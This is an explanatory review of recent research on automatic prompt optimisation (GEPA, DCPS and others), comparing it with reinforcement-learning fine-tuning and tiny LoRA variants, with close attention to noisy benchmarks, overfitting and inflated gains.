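Three questions make a very noisy test. If parent and child both have a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, the child will score higher by luck about 34 percent of the time. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA* that a child that passes this test need not beat its parent on the full validation set. Full validation corrects such mistakes but uses most of the budget. HotpotQA has 300 validation questions, so each accepted child uses 3 + 3 + 300 = 306 rollouts. After scoring the original system, a budget of 6,871 rollouts allows at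 most 21 accepted children.

GEPA may use up a small budget before it finds a better prompt. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that with 250 calls, 15 of 21 GEPA runs returned the original prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5 percent did. The search can also take hours, because GEPA makes proposals one at a time. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) shows that making several at once uses the same budget in less time and gives better results.

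### A frontier of three prompts

The obvious parent to choose in step 1 is the version with the highest average. Agrawal and colleagues found that a search that always does this tends to get stuck, spending its budget on small changes to one good prompt. GEPA therefore chooses from the Pareto frontier, which here means the versions that do best on at least one validation question and that no other version beats overall. Suppose there are three prompts and three questions:

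| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

GEPA first lists the best prompts for each question: A and C for question 1, A for question 2, and B for question 3. It then removes any prompt that another dominates, meaning the other does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C. A remains best on two questions and B on one, so GEPA chooses A as the parent with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

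B and C have the same average, but the model solves question 3 only with B. B's wording may contain something useful that A lacks. A search that always picked the prompt with the best average would never build on B.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this Pareto rule with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on four tasks, keeping the rest of GEPA the same. The average score started at 48.84. It rose to 54.89 when the search always chose the best version, to 53.95 when it kept the best four as in ProTeGi, and to 61.28 with the Pareto rule. On these tasks, about half of GEPA's gain came from how it chose parents. They don't report how much the scores varied across repeated searches, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was luck.

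### What the evolved prompt contains

In the HotpotQA system, the seed prompt for writing the second search query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." These are some parts of the page of advice that GEPA put in its place for GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Words from the evolved prompt | What they add |
|---|---|
| "The first hop query is the original question" | what the system has already searched for |
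| "generate a query to retrieve documents not found in first hop" | what makes a query useful |
| "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question" | a common mistake |
| "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" | a sample query, for when the summary covers only a small parish |

The seed prompt omits the fact that a first search has taken place. Without that information, rephrasing the question is sensible, but it mostly finds the same documents again. The evolved prompt mainly adds a description of the model's job, which a person who understood the system could also have written. It contains very little knowledge about the world.

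Other evolved prompts add little beyond the grader's requirements. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. The new prompt included instructions to give only the boxed answer and follow the answer key's conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had nearly matched the key now matched it exactly.

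Agrawal and colleagues showed how much formatting can change a score by running GEPA in reverse, to find a prompt that would lower the score. With the starting prompt, GPT-5 Mini solved 76 percent of AIME 2025. The search added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and the score fell to 10 percent. Most responses now ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. The model's mathematical ability was unchanged, since its weights were the same.

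### The comparison with GRPO

The main experiment used six tasks. HotpotQA requires finding the right Wikipedia articles to answer a question, and HoVer requires finding them to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model obeys exact instructions about its output, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, the model rewrites a private request so that an outside model can help without seeing personal details. AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math test mathematics.

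GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, had 24,000 training rollouts on each task. GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051, which roughly matched what MIPROv2 used. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B:

| Task | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 |
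| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 |

In the published abstract, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average and by up to 19 points on a single task. Nearly all of the average lead comes from the two retrieval tasks, where GEPA led by 19.0 and 13.7 points. Over the other four tasks, its lead averaged only about 0.7 points. GRPO won on AIME by 6 points, but that is a difference of 9 correct attempts out of 150 (five attempts at each of 30 problems), which could easily be chance.

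GRPO needs the weights, so it could not run on GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA raised that model's average from 53.03 to 65.22, compared with 59.14 for TextGrad and 58.67 for MIPROv2. Besides the 31 points on HotpotQA, the model gained 10 on AIME and about 5 on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a variant that combines modules from two successful lines of prompts. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average further, to 66.36, but lowered Qwen's to 52.40. On IFBench, Qwen dropped to 28.23, well below its starting score.

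*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) later found smaller gains. It tested GEPA on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of questions, and GEPA beat the starting prompt in five of the ten cases. HotpotQA again showed the clearest improvement, but the gains were 10.3 and 8.7 points, compared with 20 for Qwen3 8B earlier. One likely reason is that Zhou and Cheng gave the model three retrieved passages with each question, so it didn't have to write a second search query, the step where GEPA's HotpotQA prompt had helped most.

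### Moving a prompt to another model

Agrawal and colleagues also took the prompts that GEPA had evolved for Qwen3 8B and gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini unchanged. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose from 53.03 to 62.03, which was about three quarters of the gain from running GEPA on it directly and more than TextGrad or MIPROv2 achieved by optimising on it. On HoVer, the Qwen3 8B prompts scored 54.67, while the prompts GEPA had evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini scored 51.67. Someone could therefore search for prompts on a small, cheap model and use them on a larger one.

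Other experiments have had mixed results:

- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 combinations in which one model received a prompt optimised for another. The average score on chess puzzles rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49 to 17.59 percent.
- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 as well, but by less. In a few cases they did worse than the initial prompt.
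- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested transfer on ANLI, where a model has to judge whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 percent, and the models gave the same answer as before on about 90 percent of the questions.

The prompt's content probably explains much of the difference. GPT-4.1 Mini needs information about the first search as much as Qwen does, so a description of the system helps both. ANLI is a single short task with no hidden system to describe, so a prompt optimised for it is more likely to correct one model's mistakes, which another model may not make.

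### How good a test of reinforcement learning it was

GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA, which is three more right answers out of 300. A gain that small could mean that reinforcement learning works poorly on this task, or that the run was too short or badly tuned.

The use of LoRA probably doesn't explain GEPA's lead over GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues trained a rank-16 correction to the weights, and even rank 1 had been enough in Thinking Machines' experiments. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GRPO with full fine-tuning on a version of HoVer with two searches, and GEPA's lead was about the same. However, that comparison covers only one retrieval task.

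A more serious concern is that the run may have been too short. Each of the 500 training steps used 12 attempts at each of 4 questions, for a total of 24,000 rollouts. The set-up accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps, the weights changed only 25 times. Agrawal and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings by hand, but they did not estimate where GRPO would have levelled off. They note that recent GRPO projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. In other experiments, longer runs have overtaken prompt search.

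The two methods also learned from different information. When a HotpotQA run failed, GEPA received the names of the missing documents, while GRPO received only a score. Agrawal and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of learning through language, and it is a real advantage wherever a grader can explain its scores. But the difference makes it hard to separate the value of the search from that of the extra information. GEPA's lead was also largest on the retrieval tasks, where the feedback was this specific.

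The rollout counts put GEPA at a disadvantage, because its count includes validation while GRPO's 24,000 covers only training. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts to reach its best results. The experiment is good evidence that prompt search gains more than reinforcement learning from a few thousand rollouts, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning levels off at a lower score.

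### Plain guessing with the same models

APE had already done well by collecting guesses and keeping the best. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, asked how much GEPA adds to that. Chen's control method, DCPS, shows the model a few random training examples, asks for a prompt, and scores it on 15 to 50 validation questions. If the new prompt beats the best so far, it takes its place. DCPS never looks at a trace or a mistake, and it never revises a prompt. Chen ran it on the same six tasks and two models, and ran GEPA again for comparison:

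| Task | GPT-4.1 Mini: start | GEPA | DCPS | Qwen3 8B: start | GEPA | DCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 65.00 | 59.00 | 40.33 | 63.33 | 61.33 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 49.83 | 51.53 | 38.61 | 40.65 | 43.88 |
| HoVer | 40.33 | 49.67 | 54.67 | 33.67 | 53.33 | 56.67 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 90.10 | 94.09 | 81.55 | 87.57 | 90.02 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 47.33 | 59.33 | 55.33 |
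| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 64.21 | 59.52 | 65.01 | 70.57 | 65.08 |
| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 51.08 | 62.46 | 62.05 |

On GPT-4.1 Mini, DCPS and GEPA had the same average score. DCPS used 55 percent fewer rollouts per task on average (1,761 against 3,936) and cost 32 percent less. For HotpotQA, DCPS wrote only 20 prompts and tested each on 50 questions.

GEPA and DCPS tie overall, but their results differ by task. DCPS did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer, while GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math with both models and on AIME with Qwen. GEPA's advantage is mostly on tasks that need more reasoning. With six times as many rollouts on HotpotQA, DCPS rose to 63.67 on GPT-4.1 Mini, close to GEPA's 65.00, but barely changed on Qwen. The pattern across tasks fits the idea that traces help to locate a mistake in a long chain of steps, but it doesn't prove it, because GEPA differs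 from DCPS in several other ways.

The PUPA results show how reading traces can backfire. For the module that removes personal details, DCPS produced a 742-character prompt with one general rule. GEPA produced a 6,074-character prompt full of exceptions drawn from particular training cases, and Chen found that these exceptions did not carry over to the test questions.

The tie also depends on which HoVer run is counted. DCPS first had 620 rollouts there and scored 45.67 on GPT-4.1 Mini, which would have made the average 59.64. Chen judged that budget too small and instead reported a run with 7,068 rollouts, slightly more than GEPA had. The comparison also uses only one random run (a single seed) of each search, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence of which method is better.

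Choosing prompts by their validation score led to overfitting. When Chen gave DCPS more rollouts on LiveBench-Math, validation scores rose and test scores fell. On IFBench, the chosen prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7 percent in validation and 51.5 percent in the test. Chen attributes such gaps to small validation sets and to selecting prompts that scored well by chance. The IFBench gap probably also has another cause, because the test in Agrawal and colleagues' version of the task uses kinds of instruction that never appear in training or validation.

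In Chen's audit, DCPS raised Qwen's average by 11 points without any written feedback on mistakes. Chen did not run GRPO on these tasks, but in the earlier experiment GRPO raised Qwen's average by less than 4 points. Much of GEPA's lead over GRPO may therefore come from having a language model write complete instructions, whether or not it reads the traces first.

Chen also tested reinforcement learning in StablePrompt, where it trains the model that writes the prompts. Without that training, scores were about the same on classification tasks but 1.8 to 4.4 points lower on general knowledge questions and more open-ended tasks. On the 24 small tasks that APE had used, the untrained prompt writer made up the difference when it ran for 100 rounds, compared with 30 for the trained one.

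The mathematics scores are the hardest to interpret. Before any optimisation, Qwen3 8B scored 27.33 percent on AIME 2025 in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment and 47.33 percent in Chen's. On LiveBench-Math, the scores were 48.70 and 65.01 percent. The starting scores on the other four tasks agree to within about two points, so the gap in mathematics probably comes from something specific to long mathematical answers, such as the length limit or the way the grader extracts the final number. Neither paper explains the gap. GRPO beat GEPA on AIME with a score of 38 percent, which is lower than Chen got from the same model without optimisation, so some of the gains on that task may have come from repairing a poor set-up.

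## Seventy-two prompt optimisation runs, half of them below the starting score

GEPA gained most where the starting prompt left out something the model needed to know. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often prompt optimisation helps on other tasks. They ran each of six methods three times on each of four tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-priced Anthropic model. In 49 percent of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored lower on the test than the original.

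Zhang and colleagues tested six methods, which did not include GEPA. Two were APE and a search for worked examples in the style of DSPy, MIPRO's software library. A third, OPRO, shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. The other three, EvoPrompt, PromptBreeder and their own method, PROSE, mutate and combine prompts. Each method tried about 100 candidate prompts on 20 training questions, and the test used 100 other questions.

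The tasks were assessing answers (Feedback-Bench and HelpSteer2), responding to difficult requests from real users (WildBench) and summarising news articles (XSum). Zhang and colleagues repeated everything on Nova Lite, a cheaper model from Amazon. The table gives the range of the six methods' average scores and the number of methods that beat the unoptimised prompt:

| Task | Haiku: start | Six methods | Above start | Nova Lite: start | Six methods | Above start |
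|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 81.4–83.5 | 1 | 80.4 | 80.2–81.9 | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 69.3–74.8 | 6 | 70.7 | 69.1–72.8 | 1 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 65.1–69.6 | 2 | 64.6 | 60.2–65.6 | 1 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 74.7–76.6 | 2 | 73.5 | 71.8–73.9 | 1 |

Results differed widely between tasks, which the comparison with a coin flip doesn't show. With Haiku, all six methods gained on HelpSteer2, by an average of 4.8 points. On the other three tasks, 12 of the 18 averages were below the starting score, but the average losses were only 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 points. Losses that small could come from chance variation in the baseline. All 18 runs on a task share one baseline score, so if the unoptimised prompt scored half a point too high by chance, several runs would count as failures for that reason alone.

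HelpSteer2 requires ratings against a rubric in JSON, a structured data format. Haiku can write JSON but answers in prose unless told otherwise. The three methods that scored above 74 all found prompts with the same structure, and EvoPrompt did best, with 74.8. APE and the DSPy-style search gained less than 2 points, presumably because they didn't find that structure. The other tasks accept free text, which Haiku writes well by default.

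On Nova Lite, only PromptBreeder beat the unoptimised prompt on HelpSteer2, by 2.1 points. Nova Lite started higher than Haiku there, so its answers may already have been closer to the right form. The pattern reversed on Feedback-Bench, but no method gained more than 1.5 points, so the reversal is weak evidence. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* has a clearer example of gains that depend on the model. The prompt with the largest gain on the model it was optimised for, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

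### Do the prompts in a pipeline depend on each other?

Some optimisers, including MIPROv2, search for the prompts of several steps together. A joint search is worthwhile only if the best prompt for one step depends on the prompt used for another. Zhang and colleagues tested for this dependence in a separate experiment without an optimiser. They built two-step pipelines for HotpotQA, XSum and a programming task, generated ten prompts for each step, and ran all 100 pairs on 30 questions per task. With two models, this produced 18,000 scored answers.

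They then used an analysis of variance, which splits the differences among scores by source, such as the difficulty of the question and the quality of the prompt at each step. The interaction is the part that matters for joint search. It measures how much better or worse particular pairs of prompts do than their separate effects would predict. Without interaction, a prompt that adds 3 points and another that adds 2 should add 5 together.

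For Haiku on HotpotQA, the difficulty of the questions explained 91.3 percent of the variance. The second step's prompt explained 0.37 percent and the interaction 0.18 percent, and 8.1 percent was noise. To compare these shares fairly, the analysis divides each by the number of independent comparisons behind it, which is 9 for the prompt, 9 × 9 = 81 for the interaction and 29 × 99 = 2,871 for the noise. The ratio of interaction to noise is then

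(0.18 / 81) / (8.1 / 2,871) = 0.79.

Noise alone would give a ratio of about 1. The ratio for the second step's prompt was 14.6, so that prompt had a small but real effect. The interaction ratio was below 1 in all six combinations of model and task. Choosing the best prompt for each step separately always came within 3.3 points of the best pair.

This is good evidence against joint search in simple two-step pipelines. The study could have missed a single unusually good pair, because a right-or-wrong score on 30 questions has a standard error of up to 9 points. Zhang and colleagues expect interactions to be more likely in pipelines with loops, more steps, or steps that exchange data in a strict format.

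### What a score on 20 questions can show

If answers are either right or wrong, the score of a prompt with true accuracy p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70 percent accuracy on 20 questions, that is 10.2 percentage points. Most of the differences between prompts in Zhang and colleagues' study were much smaller.

With so few questions, luck also inflates the winning prompt's score by more. If 100 prompts all had a true accuracy of 70 percent and their errors were independent, the best score would average 93 percent, which is 23 points too high.

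The real bias is smaller, because all the candidates answer the same questions and so their errors are correlated. An easy set of questions raises every score, including the starting prompt's, and the comparison cancels that part out. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the bias that remains. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and e the standard deviation of the error that each candidate does not share with the others. The winner's measured gain then exceeds its true gain by an average of

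κ · e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 2.51 for 100.

Suppose that two candidates typically get different results on 10 percent of questions. The variance of the difference between their scores is then about 0.10 per question, and each candidate contributes half of it, so with 20 questions e is √(0.05/20), or 5 points. If s is 3 points, the best of 100 candidates will look 10.8 points better than it is. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.4 points and the bias to 1.5. Zhang and colleagues found gaps between training and test scores of no more than 5.6 points, perhaps because their open-ended tasks have graded scores, which tend to vary less.

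Hu and Tang measured this bias in GEPA, using Qwen3.5-4B, by scoring its prompts on 600 questions that the search never used. With 16 validation questions, the gain on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, was 38.8 points by GEPA's own scores but 19.2 on the unused questions. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the gain was 18.8 points by GEPA's scores and 1.2 on the unused questions. With 256 validation questions, the two measures of the gain were within 3 points of each other.

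The small validation set exaggerated GEPA's gains but did not make its prompts worse. The real gain on TREC was about 19 points whether GEPA had 16, 64 or 256 validation questions, probably because a small set leaves more of the budget for trying new prompts. MIPROv2 benefits less from that saving because it writes its candidate prompts in advance. It gained 11.4 points on TREC with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16.

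Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions. This removes the average bias, though a single estimate of the gain is still typically off by about 6 points.

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much worse case of overfitting. With 30 training examples, a reimplementation of GEPA lowered GPT-4o-mini's test score on hard arithmetic problems from 62.4 to 34.0 percent, while a fixed prompt written for the task scored 70.0. But the original prompt had scored only about 33 percent on the training problems, and the gap between that and its test score is hard to explain by chance. Some of the drop may therefore come from a difference between the two sets or in how they were graded.

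### Why more questions may not be enough

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, gave their optimiser much more data. They used GPT-4o-mini both to answer the questions and to rewrite the prompt after mistakes. Over six tasks, the optimised prompts averaged 74.1, 74.3 and 74.0 percent with 100, 200 and 300 examples, against 74.5 percent for the original prompts. Adding the five solved examples most similar to each question worked better, reaching 78.3 percent with 300 examples to choose from. The search ran for only three rounds and used a fairly weak model to write the prompts, so a stronger search might have found better ones.

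In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why a prompt search can fail even with plenty of data. Some of the variance in scores between prompts comes from chance in the model's responses, and some comes from real differences between the prompts. With K questions and M responses to each, the chance part is roughly p(1 − p)/(KM), so more sampling shrinks it but doesn't make the real differences larger.

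Suppose the true accuracies of a set of prompts have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the model answers 30 questions once with each prompt, with about a 50 percent chance of getting each question right. Real differences between the prompts then add 4 square points to the variance of the scores, and chance adds 83. Only about 5 percent of the variance comes from real differences between the prompts.

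Gao and colleagues found that real differences between prompts were large on IFBench and small on AIME. GEPA raised Qwen3-4B from 35.0 to 39.1 percent on IFBench but left it at about 47 percent on AIME 2025. Adding more questions shrank the real differences on both benchmarks, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another and the effects cancel out, but on AIME the differences shrank faster than the noise did.

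They therefore trained a prompt-writing model on two of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, chosen because their success rates varied most from prompt to prompt. The resulting prompt scored 54.0 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 47.0 for the original prompt and 47.2 after training on all 30 problems. It instructed the model to write out all its thinking, including doubts, dead ends and backtracking, so much of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Training on a second pair of problems gave 50.1 percent, and training on single problems gave 47.8 and 45.0. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best result was only 1.4 points above the starting score.

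### A ten-minute test for headroom

Zhang and colleagues propose generating 10 to 20 candidate prompts and scoring them on 20 held-out questions before paying for a full search. If the best candidate beats the unoptimised prompt by more than 2 points, the task probably has room for improvement and a full search is worthwhile. Otherwise, it is better to keep the original prompt. They estimate that the test takes ten minutes and costs about $5.

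They report that the test perfectly separates HelpSteer2 from the three other tasks. But this is based on one optimisation success and three failures on one model, and the 2-point threshold has not been tested on a new task. The gains they cite in support come from the best full searches, which added 6.8 points on HelpSteer2 and between 0.6 and 1.1 on the other tasks. APE, which resembles the test because it mainly generates and ranks prompts, gained only 1.3 points on HelpSteer2. A small batch of candidates could easily miss the JSON format and make the task appear to have no headroom.

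False alarms are also likely when answers are marked only right or wrong. With 20 questions, each is worth 5 points, so one lucky answer is enough to pass the threshold. If e is 5 points, as in the earlier example, the best of 20 candidates that are no better than the original will look about 9 points better on average. Scoring the winner again on fresh questions would catch most of these false alarms.

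### Which edits help

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied individual edits instead of finished prompts. They collected logs from MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA on eleven benchmarks and five models. Their main analysis compares 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2, weighted to adjust for differences in the earlier prompt, such as its length and score.

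Four associations survived a correction for the number of tests:

| Edit | Type of task | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|
| adding redundant or irrelevant material | step-by-step manipulation of symbols | −6.0 points |
| asking the model to monitor its own reasoning | step-by-step manipulation of symbols | +6.2 points |
| adding directives such as "make sure to" or "do not" | arithmetic | −10.3 points |
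| asking for brevity or simplicity | logic | −8.3 points |

A request for brevity plausibly hurts on logic puzzles because it may cut the reasoning short. The arithmetic result is less secure, because models already got 97 percent of those problems right, which left scores much more room to fall than to rise, and because most of the effect came from one of the two datasets. Optimisers also tend to add directives after a failure and to change several things at once. These results are associations in the logs, and nobody has tested them by making one edit at a time.

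Gong and Wen also found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many questions the model initially got wrong and how much prompt optimisation raised its score. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a better prompt will help much. The model may be failing because it cannot do the task, in which case prompt search can add little.

### When prompt edits stop helping

Sometimes the pipeline around the model limits performance. In *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, inspected each step of a failing pipeline and edited the prompts first. It could change the pipeline itself only if the remaining failures seemed to have a cause other than the prompts.

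With GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA, most of the improvement came from two prompt edits, which told the model to answer briefly and always to give an answer. They raised the validation score from 39 to 70 percent. Most of the remaining failures were due to missing documents, so rewording the final answer could not fix them.

On HoVer, Claude Code extended the pipeline from three searches to four or five, and GPT-4.1-mini's score rose to 84.4 percent, compared with 59.7 after GEPA's prompt search. On IFBench, Claude Code added ordinary code to make answers satisfy the instructions, and the score rose to 93.7 percent, compared with 54.8. Across these two benchmarks and three models, the redesigned pipelines beat GEPA by an average of 33.8 points. The IFBench gain comes partly from the added code, so it is little evidence of how well the model follows instructions. Results varied a lot between runs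 because in some of them Claude Code never found a useful change to the pipeline.

### Do newer models leave less for prompts to add?

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) showed that elaborate prompting could beat specialised training. Its method, Medprompt, finds solved examples similar to each question, adds reasoning written by GPT-4, and takes a vote over several runs with the answer options shuffled. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4 with Medprompt made 27 percent fewer errors than the best specialist model and was the first to score above 90 percent.

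A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. With a plain prompt, it scored 96.0 percent on MedQA, compared with 90.2 for GPT-4 with Medprompt, but it scored lower on one set of clinical questions, 93.6 to 95.8. Since o1-preview was a stronger model in general, these scores alone don't show that prompting had become less useful. Changing o1-preview's own prompt gave better evidence. Five solved examples lowered its MedQA score, and a more detailed task description helped only slightly. Voting over several runs still helped on every benchmark, but that gain comes more from extra computation than from better wording.

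Zhang and colleagues argue that training now builds in many of the techniques that prompt optimisers used to discover, such as step-by-step reasoning. They tested only two models, neither at the frontier, so their own experiments can't establish a trend. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) supports the argument more directly with results from programming tasks. Worked examples brought average gains of more than ten points for GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, but small gains or losses for GPT-4o. Some other newer models still benefited.

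One reason for the smaller gains is that strong models now usually reason without being asked. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models, of which Qwen4-Max was the most accurate on mathematics. With its reasoning mode off, asking it to think step by step raised its MATH-500 score by only 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone. But when asked for the answer alone, it still wrote a long reply 79 percent of the time. Ariel and colleagues then forced short answers by beginning the answer for the model and cutting it off after 16 tokens. Step-by-step reasoning scored 16.0 points higher than these forced answers, so the model still benefits greatly from reasoning, even though asking for it adds little.

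The same experiments suggest that solved examples can lower accuracy by leading models to skip their reasoning. When 29 open models were given five example arithmetic questions with only the answers, the share of long replies fell from 44 to 4 percent and accuracy fell by an average of 5.7 points.

Other results show that prompts can still add a lot. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that optimised prompts beat careful hand-written ones on scientific reasoning, though it tested only four models on two benchmarks. In *PRIME* (2026), a structured prompt raised average accuracy on algorithmic tasks from 37.4 to 90.0 percent. Smaller models had larger relative gains, mainly because they started lower. In percentage points, the gain was roughly the same across models until scores approached the maximum.

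Kassianik and colleagues ran GEPA on two small OpenAI models. Over six benchmarks, it added an average of 18.4 points to the older model, GPT-4.1-mini, and 10.8 to the newer one, GPT-5.4-mini. On HotpotQA, GEPA raised the newer model's score only from 55.6 to 56.2 percent. Claude Code raised it to 69.6 when it edited only the prompt, so the limit was in GEPA's search. On LiveBench-Math, GEPA helped the newer model more than the older one, by 25.5 points against 11.5. GPT-5.4-mini had often given very short or malformed final answers on that benchmark, and a better prompt can correct many of these even if the model's mathematics stays the same.

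## How thirteen trained numbers can raise a maths score

Fine-tuning, unlike prompt search, changes a model's weights, but it can raise scores by changing them very little. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They used GRPO to train only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and the model's score rose from 76 to 91 percent. With 120 numbers, it reached 95 percent.

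### From millions of numbers to thirteen

The size of a LoRA correction depends on how wide the model is. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with seven matrices to adapt, for a total of 196. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tried very small updates on ten models, including this one. They count 81 million trained numbers for LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B at rank 32. At rank 1, the smallest setting, that comes to about 2.5 million.

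LoRA-XS, an earlier method that Morris and colleagues build on, removes the dependence on width. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each piece takes one direction in the input, stretches it, and turns it into one direction in the output. The r strongest pieces give the approximation W ≈ U Σ Vᵀ, where V contains the input directions, U the output directions and Σ the strengths. LoRA-XS freezes all three and trains only a small matrix R with r rows and r columns:

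W′ = W + U Σ R Vᵀ.

R controls how the strongest input directions feed into the strongest output directions. It has r² numbers however wide the model is. At rank 1, that is one number per matrix, or 196 for the whole model.

TinyLoRA, the new method, replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

W′ = W + U Σ ( v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u ) Vᵀ.

Each P is an r-by-r matrix of random numbers drawn before training, and training changes only the u multipliers v₁ to v_u. Morris and colleagues set r to 2 because larger values gave worse results. With r = 2 and u = 1, a single multiplier scales all four random numbers in P together. Setting it to zero restores the original model.

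Several matrices can also share the same multipliers, while each keeps its own U, Σ and V. If every 16 matrices share one number, the 196 matrices form 12 full groups and one partial group, which makes 13 numbers. If all 196 share one number, it controls the whole update, and training it still raised the GSM8K score by about 4 points.

| Method | Trained numbers per matrix | Smallest total for Qwen2.5-7B |
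|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all of them | 7.6 billion |
| LoRA | r × (rows + columns) | about 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS | r² | 196 |
| TinyLoRA | u, which several matrices can share | 1 |

### How large the gain was

The rise from 76 to 91 percent probably overstates the improvement in mathematics. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues take their starting scores from an earlier project, SimpleRL-Zoo, which measured the same model at 88.2 percent on GSM8K. Compared with that score, training the 13 numbers adds only 3.6 points. The 12-point gap between the two scores for the model before this training most likely comes from differences in the prompt, the answer format or the sampling method.

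The gains on harder problems are larger. These are the scores after training on 8,523 difficult maths problems:

| Test | Start | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
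| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

Training thirteen numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87 percent of it. The first and last columns come from SimpleRL-Zoo, so differences in testing may account for part of the gaps. Smaller models needed larger updates. On the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, training 16 numbers gave only 29 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning.

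Kulkarni and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MATH-500 score by only 2.9 points, even with ordinary LoRA, while Morris and colleagues report a gain of 10 points from training 13 numbers. This smaller gain is another reason to suspect that the low starting scores partly reflect the test set-up.

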